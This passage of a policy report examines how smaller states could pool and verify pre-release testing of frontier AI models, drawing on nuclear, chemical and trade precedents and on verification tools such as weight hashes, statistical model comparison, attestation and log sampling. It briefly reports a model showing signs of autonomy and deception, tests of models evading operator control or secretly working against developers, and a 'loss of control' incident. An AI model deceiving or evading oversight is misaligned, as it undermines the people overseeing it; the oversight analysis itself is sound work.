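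A public repository would help a country with no agreements, which could read the results without asking anyone. But the results that matter most before a release are usually sensitive. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

### Building a model together

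Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, argue that buying access, even on good terms, leaves the most important decisions to others. A customer has no say in how a developer trains a model, how fast the developer proceeds or whether training rewards honesty. A group of states that built its own model could decide these things together, and no foreign government could withdraw the model. Bengio and others published a blueprint for this idea in November 2025. They warned countries without leading models or hardware that they would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

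Until recently, a training run on this scale needed a vast number of chips in one place. Distributed training now allows data centres in different countries to work on the same model, so Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and another member its computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that developers have not yet tried the newest of these techniques at the scale of the largest models. They also note that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, a total that pooling does not increase.

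Even a successful project might not escape American control. Japan's Noetra initiative, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Leicht warns that ministers who have paid for a national champion will be slow to admit that it has fallen behind, and may push their own hospitals and companies to use it. A shared model would therefore be a poor response to a cut-off next year. A model well below the frontier may still be useful, because institutes could practise difficult joint tests on it without anyone's permission.

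### Seeking a UN institution

A worldwide institution could include the United States and China, which a coalition of smaller states cannot, and give governments without an AI industry a formal say. The leaders of Finland and Norway, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre, took a first step on 21 September 2026 with the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call asks companies to test models before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities.

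Twenty countries and the European Union had signed the Call when The Straits Times listed the signatories in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Japan and South Korea were not on the list, and Hindustan Times named the United States, China, Britain and France among the others missing. Hindustan Times also noted that the Call creates no agency and doesn't specify which capabilities would prompt a meeting.

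The governments most involved in testing were therefore largely absent, as the next table shows. It counts the Australian–Canadian memorandum among the ties.

| Government | Known testing ties | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 | No | No |
| United States | 3 | No | No |
| Canada | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | 2 | Yes | No |
| Singapore | 2 | Yes | No |
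| South Korea | 2 | No | No |
| EU | 1 | Yes | No |
| Japan | 1 | No | No |
| Norway | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Of the ten known pairs, only Singapore–EU and Canada–Australia connect two signatories of the Call for Control. Britain stayed off both lists but took part in the Paris meeting, where Prime Minister Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise and said he would put AI high on the agenda of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk and said that states could monitor models in different ways. Both governments seem more willing to cooperate on methods than to sign declarations.

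A UN institution needs the two leading powers to take part, which is both its attraction and the obstacle to creating it. The day after the Call's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. OpenAI has been more favourable, and Gizmodo quotes a memo by OpenAI's leaders in support of an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, but a company's support doesn't secure its government's. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against developers now (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

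For testing and incident sharing, a small coalition looks like the best place to start. It needs no new chips or UN consensus, and members that also bargain for model access can bring whatever they obtain to the coalition. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said practical work had to back up international cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. States have done such work in other fields, and four of their methods could apply here.

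### Accepting each other's tests

Chemical companies once had to repeat safety tests for each country in which they wanted to sell a product. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data. The guidelines describe how to do each test, and the principles cover how the laboratory is run, such as who recorded what and whether the raw data are still in the archive.

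Countries can trust one another's results because each inspects its own laboratories and audits their studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms, as Singapore, India and South Africa have. The OECD estimates that the system saves more than €300 million a year.

Members accept only the data, so a government can accept another country's pesticide study and still ban a product that its neighbour allows. This freedom makes acceptance much easier to agree to. In AI, Canada could accept UK AISI's record of a hacking test without repeating the test, then decide for itself whether Canadian hospitals should use the model.

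AI institutes do not yet have the settled methods that the chemicals system depends on. A developer may also change a model's filters overnight, whereas a chemical stays the same from one laboratory to another. The network's first joint exercise showed that testers' choices affect the score. An acceptable test record would have to identify the exact model version, its safeguards, the instructions and the effort spent on getting the best performance.

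The Common Criteria arrangement deals with a different problem, which is that some countries can't do their own testing. It covers the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States started it in 1998, and it now has more than 30 members. Some members license laboratories and issue certificates. The rest only accept certificates, so they benefit from testing without paying for a national scheme. Members that issue certificates periodically assess each other's schemes.

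In 2014 the arrangement's members had to narrow what they would recognise automatically, mostly to products tested against jointly written requirements or at the lower levels of scrutiny. A group of European countries kept a separate agreement to recognise more of each other's certificates. In 2019 Britain stopped issuing certificates and only accepted those from other members. Its partners could cope because other countries still issued them.

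An AI arrangement might begin with Britain, Singapore and Japan issuing test results, and Norway and Kenya accepting them. With only one issuer, the arrangement would again be hub-and-spoke. With two or three, the other countries would still have a source of results if one issuer lost access to models or closed its testing programme, provided that each issuer could test the same kinds of risk.

### Inspection by neighbours

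Argentina and Brazil both ran uranium enrichment programmes in the 1980s, outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and with little outside inspection of their most sensitive plants. Each had reason to fear that the other was working towards a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for and inspect their nuclear material. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. In a separate agreement that year, the two countries and ABACC also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their work through its own inspections.

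This worked partly because each country inspected the other and had secrets of its own to protect, so an inspector who behaved badly abroad would invite the same treatment at home. The two countries also had comparable expertise, and both disliked the established nuclear powers imposing rules on them. They protected commercial secrets too. Brazil kept its centrifuges behind panels, which led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004. The compromise let inspectors track the uranium without fully seeing the machines.

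Canada and France are a plausible pair for an AI version. Canada has Cohere, France has Mistral, and both companies signed the Paris Call, in which developers of advanced models promise to help qualified independent experts evaluate them. French testers could examine an unreleased Cohere model while Canadian testers examined a Mistral one, under the same secrecy rules. Neither government could demand more intrusive tests than it was willing to allow at home.

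Such visits would reveal little about the latest American models, which are more capable, but they would give both institutes experience with unreleased models, something the network's joint exercises have not provided. The method is much less promising for Britain and Norway, because Norway has no comparable developer for British inspectors to visit.

### Turning separate duties into a common one

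From the mid-1950s, the United States supplied research reactors and nuclear fuel under bilateral agreements that allowed American inspectors to check that nobody used them for weapons. This was a hub-and-spoke system with the United States as the hub. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and in the early 1960s the United States began transferring inspections to it through three-way agreements with the agency and each receiving state. Japan was among the first. Recipients still promised peaceful use, but the IAEA now checked that they all kept this promise, using similar methods for each.

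The United States suspended its own inspection rights without giving them up, so that it could revive them if the agency's inspections stopped. This made the transfer safer for the United States as the hub. The agency needed inspectors and a standard set of procedures before it could take over. The process was uneven, and in western Europe the United States accepted inspections by Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear body.

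The United States, as the hub, wanted this change. It gained inspections that other countries found more credible than its own, and it could still refuse to supply fuel. In AI, the hub's support is the hardest condition to meet. A developer might see a comparable advantage in incident reporting, because one form, one deadline and one contact point would be less work than a different set for each country that writes its own rules.

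Governments could attach the same annex to each of their agreements with developers. Developers would report serious incidents to a shared office, which would alert every participating state and send the technical details only to those affected. Each government would keep its own right to ask questions if the office failed. The signatories of the Paris Call could start with this annex, since they have agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation on incidents. They could draft it without American consent, though the American government could still tell a developer to report to Washington first.

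### Joining up separate deals

In the 1990s, the European Union had separate free-trade agreements with Poland, Hungary and other countries. Each agreement had rules of origin, which set how much of a product had to come from the two parties for it to enter duty-free. If the rule required 60 per cent, a Polish machine with 40 per cent Polish content, 30 per cent Hungarian and 30 per cent from elsewhere would fail, because the Hungarian parts would count as foreign. The manufacturer would do better to buy its parts in the EU, which would reduce trade between Poland and Hungary.

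From 1997, a pan-European system let inputs from all participating countries count together, a practice called cumulation. The same machine then had 70 per cent qualifying content and entered duty-free. Governments could keep their separate agreements instead of replacing them with one large treaty, but they had to put identical rules of origin into all of them. Cumulation worked only among countries that had agreements with each other.

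Test results could cumulate in the same way. If Singapore's agreements with Britain and the EU contained the same clause on onward sharing, the EU could treat a British result as if Singapore had produced it. Following the European precedent would also require a British–EU agreement with that clause, and none is known. Without one, Britain would rely on Singapore to ensure that the EU kept British information confidential.

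Once two or three agreements contain the clause, other governments should want to adopt it, because each one that does gets the results of all the others. The clause would also remove the hub's power to decide who learns what. A hub that values that power will resist, so smaller states would be wise to agree on the wording among themselves before they propose it to the UK or the US.

### Three states and one model

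Britain, Canada and Australia are the only three governments in the known network that each have an agreement with the other two. The *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) might complete a second such triangle, with Britain, if Canada and Norway extended it to testing. Suppose Anthropic offers the three governments' institutes access to a new model three weeks before its planned release. Anthropic suits this example because it is the only developer with published agreements with both Britain and Australia. No developer has a known testing agreement with Canada.

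The institutes divide the work. Britain tests the model's ability to hack, Canada tests whether it evades its operators' control, and Australia tests the safeguards against help with biological weapons. If each set of tests takes ten staff-weeks and each institute can spare four people, an institute that did everything itself would need 30 staff-weeks, or seven and a half weeks, and would finish long after the release. If it did one set and repeated a fifth of a partner's, it would need 12 staff-weeks and finish in three weeks.

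On the ninth day, Britain finds that the model can break into a type of server that many hospitals use. Within 24 hours it tells Canada and Australia which kind of system is at risk, and gives the technical details to Anthropic and the server's maker. Canada repeats part of the test and gets a lower success rate. The two teams compare records, find that Britain had allowed the model more attempts, and report both figures with that explanation. Canada and Australia don't have to adopt each other's conclusions. Australia accepts the result as data and tells its hospitals to install a patch before the launch, while Canada decides to wait for further tests.

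This requires six clauses.

| Clause | What it provides | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All three institutes may test the model, or one may run tests that another has designed | The developer; the US government |
| Common records | Each result comes with the version, settings, effort and logs | The developer, if the logs contain secrets |
| Acceptance | Each state treats a partner's record as valid data and draws its own conclusions | Any of the three states |
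| Onward sharing | Results pass among the three unless the developer gives a specific reason against it | The developer; the US government, if they include its classified information |
| Warning | News of a severe danger goes out within 24 hours, without the method | The developer, through a confidentiality clause |
| Continuity | If one state leaves or loses access, the other two carry on and keep sharing | The developer or the US government, by cutting off all three |

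The British and Australian agreements with Anthropic do not contain these clauses. Canada's lack of an agreement is made less serious by the fact that Canadian staff could design tests for Britain to run over the British connection. Anthropic would have to consent, and Britain would see the Canadian test questions.

The developer has the first veto, because it could give all three institutes access and still forbid them to exchange results. Each institute would then have only its own findings. The three governments should therefore negotiate permission to share results along with access, before any of them accepts access alone.

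The American government has the second. An export order like the one in June could exclude all three countries. A private request like September's could be aimed at Britain alone, in which case the continuity clause would help, because Australia could pass on its findings and take over the most urgent British tests. American officials might then extend the request to Australia. Five Eyes channels would not get around American objections, because the United States is a member.

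If the developer or the US government refused, the institutes could still practice the procedure on a Cohere model or an open-weight one, and have the clauses ready for the next offer of access.

### Objections

Critics of a coalition doubt that smaller states have enough leverage to obtain such terms. BetaKit reported that at a discussion in Ottawa in June, one participant said Canada and its allies did not have "the right chips right now", and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. The doubt is well founded if the aim is to force a developer or Washington to supply a model. Exchanging test results is a much smaller demand. It adds little burden for a developer that has already admitted one institute, and it could spare the company repeated tests in countries where it wants to sell. Another speaker reported that people working at American developers wanted middle powers "to step up to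 the plate", but this anonymous, second-hand account of some employees' views is weak evidence of what their companies would accept.

The older arrangements largely manage unequal skill among their members. The Common Criteria give weaker members a role they can fill, and the OECD checks inspectors before others rely on them. AI institutes could add limited recognition. Kenya's institute, for example, might first be recognised for tests in Kiswahili, for which it has better reviewers than Britain. A limited role hurts national pride and may reduce influence, since countries that only accept results tend to have less say over the tests. Some will remain in that position if nobody helps them pay for staff and computing power.

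Leaks are a more serious worry for unreleased models than for pesticides, which is a reason to keep groups small and share less detail. With the 2 per cent risk per partner assumed earlier, sending a report to two partners instead of nine cuts the chance of at least one leak from 17 to 4 per cent. A developer could still reasonably insist on excluding an institute after a leak.

Washington may instead offer one member a better deal. In a draft letter that Reuters reported in August and Brookings describes, the State Department tells recipients that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The immediate target was apparently a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of allies. Brookings lists stronger forms of pressure, such as licence conditions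 on advanced chips.

A simple example shows when such an offer would succeed. Suppose each member of a three-state group gains 3 from each partner's results, or 6 in total. The United States offers Australia early access worth 7 if it leaves. Australia gains 1 by accepting, while Britain and Canada lose 3 each. To keep Australia, they would have to give it more than 1, perhaps in computing time or first choice of tests, and together they could give up to 6 before losing more than they would if it left. If the American offer were worth more than 12, they could not match it. They should then let Australia go on terms that allow it to return, and keep sharing with each other. It would be better still to agree from the start that members may accept outside offers as long as they continue to share what those offers allow.

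The last objection is that access matters more than coordination, since institutes have nothing to share about a model they cannot access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would reply that access alone doesn't make a model safe. They cite UK AISI's finding that in July Mythos 5, the model Europe most wanted access to, showed clearer signs of autonomy and deception than the institute had seen before. But their argument supports having a say in how models are trained, which a testing coalition would not provide either.

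A better reply is that sharing lets institutes learn about models they can't access themselves. Suppose that, for any new model, each of three institutes has a 10 per cent chance of missing out for reasons that affect it alone, and that there is a separate 10 per cent chance of an order excluding all three. An institute on its own gets access to 81 per cent of new models (0.9 × 0.9). If the three share everything, each learns about almost 90 per cent, because when they all miss a model, it is almost always due to the common order. Coordination therefore helps against a restriction on one institute, like September's, but not against an order like June's. To guard against an order like that, a state needs a model that Washington can't switch off, even if it is weaker.

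## Verifying that an arrangement is kept

If Britain, Canada and Australia signed the six clauses in that example, each would still have to take a lot on trust. Canada could not check for itself whether Anthropic had released the model that the three institutes tested, or whether Britain had shared everything it found. A partner may need to check five claims.

| Claim | Best available check | Other evidence |
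|---|---|---|
| The public gets the model that the institutes tested | Hash of the weights, tied to the machines by attestation | Statistical comparison of answers |
| Every partner got the same version | Partners compare hashes | Partners compare answers to the same questions |
| Testers got the promised access | Evaluators inside the company | Each tester's signed list of what it received |
| The hub passed results on unaltered | Digital signatures | Numbered reports |
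| The developer reported its incidents | Random samples of complete logs | Evaluators inside the company, whistleblowers, victims' own records |

Checking whether two models or two reports are identical is largely a mathematical problem, and cheap tools can do much of it. Access and incident reporting are harder to check because the partner is looking for something it has never seen, which usually requires people inside the company.

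### Fingerprints for a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. A developer can therefore commit itself to a model without showing it to anyone:

1. Before the tests, the developer computes hashes of the weights and of the other files that shape the model's answers, such as its standing instructions and filter settings.
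2. It sends the dated hashes to every partner.
3. After the release, an inspector computes the hashes of the files in use and compares them with the earlier ones.

This costs very little. At a gigabyte a second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B takes less than 14 minutes.

Partners can also use hashes to check that they all got the same version. If the Canadian and Australian institutes have different hashes for what should be the same model, they know something is wrong without revealing anything about the model to each other. They need the developer's permission to compare hashes, but it is hard to see a good reason to refuse. Even without hashes, institutes can ask each other what access they have. In September UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. UK AISI could check part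 of that statement by asking its counterparts in Canada, Japan and Australia.

The method is weakest at the third step. A developer could commit to one file, let the institutes test it and run another for the public, so somebody has to check which file the machines are using. Legitimate changes also cause trouble. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which produces a new hash even if the answers barely change. The parties would have to agree in advance which changes require a new test and which need only a new entry in a list.

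### Comparing answers

A state with no inspector can compare what the models write. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. Suppose Canada's institute saved ten answers to each of 100 questions when it tested a model. After the release it puts the same questions to the public version, through an ordinary account, and collects another 1,000 answers. It then calculates how far apart the two sets are, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

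$$MMD^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x'* are two answers from the tested model, *y* and *y'* are two from the public one, *k* measures how similar two answers are, and *E* is the average. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set and 0.7 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4, or 0.2. Identical models should give a result of about 0, but chance will produce small differences. The institute therefore pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets, and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a result as large as the original, it concludes that the models differ.

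With about ten answers per question, the test detected a typical change to a model 77 per cent of the time. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes running the same test on three unofficial resellers of well-known models, covering eight model configurations. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on maths and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, since the test covers only the sampled answers. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in a sample of 1,000.

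False alarms are a problem too. An institute that tested an unchanged model every month at the 5 per cent significance level would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should repeat any test that shows a difference before accusing anyone. Even a real difference may have an innocent cause, such as a better filter.

UK AISI can also run a simpler check that doesn't require statistics. After each launch, it can try the attacks that worked before release on the public version to see whether the developer fixed the vulnerabilities. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its pre-release tests have found dozens of them.

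### Signing the results

If Singapore passed a British test report to the EU, the EU would want to know that nobody had changed it on the way. A digital signature can show this. UK AISI would hold a secret key and publish a matching public one. It would compute the hash of its report, use the secret key to turn that hash into a signature, and send both the report and the signature to Singapore. Anyone with the public key could then check that the signature matches the report, and the check would fail if Singapore had altered even one word.

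A hub may have good reason to leave out part of a report, though, and an ordinary signature would then fail as well. UK AISI could avoid this by dividing the report into sections, computing a hash for each and signing the combined list. Singapore could then remove three of ten sections and pass on only their hashes. The EU would be able to confirm that the other seven were genuine and would know that three were missing. (UK AISI should add some random characters to each section before hashing it, or a reader could guess the contents of a short one and check the guess.)

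The hub could also withhold an entire report. Numbering the reports helps because if the EU has British reports 14, 15 and 17, it can ask about 16.

Signatures cost almost nothing, and every secure website relies on them. They depend on the institute keeping its key secret, and they don't make a careless test any better. Anyone who later broke the underlying mathematics could also forge an old report. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, a newsletter on AI, that late in 2026 eight technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Institutes that are only now choosing a signature system should start with a post-quantum one.

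### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation connects a file to the machine that runs it, which hashes alone cannot do. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the software and weights loaded into a protected part of its memory. It uses the key to sign these hashes together with a random number that the checker has just supplied, so that the developer cannot replay an old answer. The checker then compares the signed hashes with those it received before the tests.

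Nvidia, Intel and AMD sell hardware with such features, and cloud companies already rent it out. The slowdown is usually modest, but a developer that serves the public from many thousands of processors would have to redesign part of its system. A checker would also need evidence that its questions had gone to an attested machine.

The checker has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the processor, and both are hard to do here. All three companies are American, so a state that wants protection against the US government would be relying on firms that government can give orders to. The developer has the machines in its own buildings, where it could tamper with them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected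 Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, to avoid relying on any single one. One layer consists of security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

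### Testing without seeing the model or the questions

A developer does not want to hand over its weights, and an institute does not want to reveal its questions about biological weapons. Attested hardware can let them run a test without doing either. Both sides first inspect a program that runs the test and releases only the score. The developer then sends encrypted weights to the protected machine, the institute sends encrypted questions, and each releases its decryption key only after the machine has attested that it is running the agreed program. Canada could use this to test a model over a British connection without showing Britain its questions.

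OpenMined, the non-profit that also has a research agreement with CAISI, demonstrated the approach in a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of a secret one. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion weights, while the Llama model in the network's first joint exercise has 405 billion, so the pilot is better evidence that the steps work on a small model than that they would work on a frontier model.

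Secure multi-party computation needs no trusted chip. It splits each secret number into random-looking pieces held by different computers. The number 12 might become 95 and −83, and neither piece alone reveals anything about it. The computers work on the pieces and combine only the final result. The method is slow. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token, a short piece of text, with a model of 7 billion weights. At that rate, a test in which an agent writes a million tokens would take nine and a half years. Even a system a hundred times faster would need about five weeks to run the test, and that is with a model far below the frontier.

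Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the institutes in the network's first exercise had seen only scores, they could not have explained why their results differed. Hidden tests suit fixed questions with clear answers but are much less suitable for exploratory attacks, in which the tester reads each reply before deciding what to try next.

### Sampling the logs

A partner that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether no incidents occurred or the developer chose not to report them. To check, it could ask for a random sample of the developer's records.

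Suppose 5 per cent of the records hide an event that the developer should have reported. The chance that one random record is clean is 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. A sample of 59 therefore finds at least one hidden event with a probability of about 95 per cent. More generally, if *p* is the share of records that hide an event, the smallest sample that gives this probability is

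$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to the next whole number.

| Share of records that hide an event | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The sample size needed depends on how rare the events are and whether the inspector recognises them. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the inspector overlooks one event in five, the sample for the first row rises from 59 to 74 records.

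Serious incidents are likely to be far rarer than anything in the table. Random sampling is a good way to discover that a company often runs agents without the monitoring it promised, but it is unlikely to find a single break-in like the Medicare one. An inspector looking for such a break-in would do better to search for agents that had connected to government addresses.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses the records. If the developer chooses the 59, it can pick only clean ones. Even if the inspector chooses, the developer can delete incriminating records beforehand. If it deletes four-fifths of them, about 1 per cent of the remaining records are incriminating, and the chance of finding one falls from 95 to 46 per cent. If it deletes them all, the chance is zero, and the inspector cannot distinguish the result from that of a developer with nothing to hide.

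A developer can make later edits to its logs detectable by hashing them every day together with the previous day's hash and sending the result to its partners. After the developer has sent the hash, an inspector picks record numbers at random, and the developer has to produce records that match the hash. A large gap remains because the developer may never have logged an event.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much complete records matter. Two non-profits, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Someone who had received 59 transcripts by email would have had little chance of noticing those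 gaps. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the missing transcripts out on purpose.

Courts can go further than any of these agreements because a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a foreign government would see only what became public.

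### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for records that the company did not think to offer. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted these evaluators to report incidents, examine how a company trained its models and verify that it kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment.

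Evaluators quickly set out their own terms. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked each company to admit several organisations, and evaluators to disclose the limits of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. A partner state could test the five claims here in the same way, since "testers got the access promised" is easier to check than "the company cooperated".

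The companies were slower to accept the terms on publication. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. The two largest published arrangements came after 5 October.

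| | METR at Anthropic, 15 October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must approve staff before substantive conversations |
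| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says METR has the highest of three levels of access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that because Anthropic worries about leaks between companies, even METR researchers who work with it on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

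Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, looks less independent. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On its face, that conflicts with the evaluators' condition about other business, whereas METR takes no money from AI companies.

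OpenAI signed with four organisations. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developer, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role is much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

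Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, agrees, pointing out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

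For a partner state, METR's position at Anthropic is the most useful so far, because METR can publish findings about incidents without Anthropic's approval. But METR is there by invitation, and a tester whose access can be withdrawn has reason to choose its words carefully. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, in writing about Hugging Face, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, though they stood by their findings. This kind of access also takes six skilled staff at one company for a year, which is more than some national institutes could spare.

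### Foreign institutes are still outside

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are all private organisations, not state institutes. Apollo and Faculty began in London, but that gives the British government no right to their findings. UK AISI helps fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but there is no sign that the institute receives early information in return. None of the evaluators' announced tasks is to check whether either company treats foreign testers equally or tells affected governments about incidents on time.

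Smaller states could ask the evaluators to add those questions. METR could confirm that Britain and Australia had received the same version of a model without revealing anything else about it. This may be the cheapest way for a state without staff in San Francisco to check a claim of equal treatment, although the developer would have to agree to expand the evaluators' task.

The European Union may go further. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. Setting up a permanent embedded team would be an ambitious use of the Office's existing powers, and a workshop is still some way from that.

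American legislation could also require embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Such a law would make the evaluators harder to dismiss, but Congress would have little reason to reserve places for foreign governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give institutes a much stronger role. An international network of them would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. No government that is home to a leading developer has agreed to anything close to this. The paper also repeats UK AISI's own warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a model could still be dangerous even if a partner confirmed all five claims.

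### Inspecting each other

Two parties that both have something to hide can inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil do through ABACC. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The tests covered jailbreaks, false statements and scheming, among other things. The models were already public, so neither company had to share secrets with its rival.

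Arms control offers a more demanding precedent. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues note that this contributed to later agreements, and they consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. They also describe a useful rule from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to make unarmed surveillance flights over one another. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

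Canadian and French testers could adopt the same rule for visits to Mistral and Cohere. The host company would either examine the visitors' software for anything that might copy weights or provide the computer itself. If it provided the computer, the visitors would again need hashes and attestation to check that it was running the right model. The costs are mostly travel and staff time. Each side has to trust that the other fears retaliation, but that fear can also weaken inspections, because two governments that both want their national company to look good may quietly agree to be lenient. Publishing the results or adding a third state's inspectors would make such an agreement more difficult.

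### Whose consent each check needs

| Consent needed from | What a smaller state can check |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Whether a public model's answers have changed; whether old attacks still work; whether its own servers show signs of a break-in |
| Partner states | Whether reports are genuine, complete and in sequence; who received access and when |
| The developer | Hashes of closed weights, attestation, hidden tests, log samples and embedded staff |
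| The hub government | Classified results; access for foreign officials when an export order or a request stands in the way |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) likewise sorts ten methods by how much consent they require. Most of them concern a different promise, that no country is secretly training a large model or running an undeclared data centre. A state can look for those from outside with satellite images or data on energy use. Satellite images would not help Canada find out which version of a model its testers had received.

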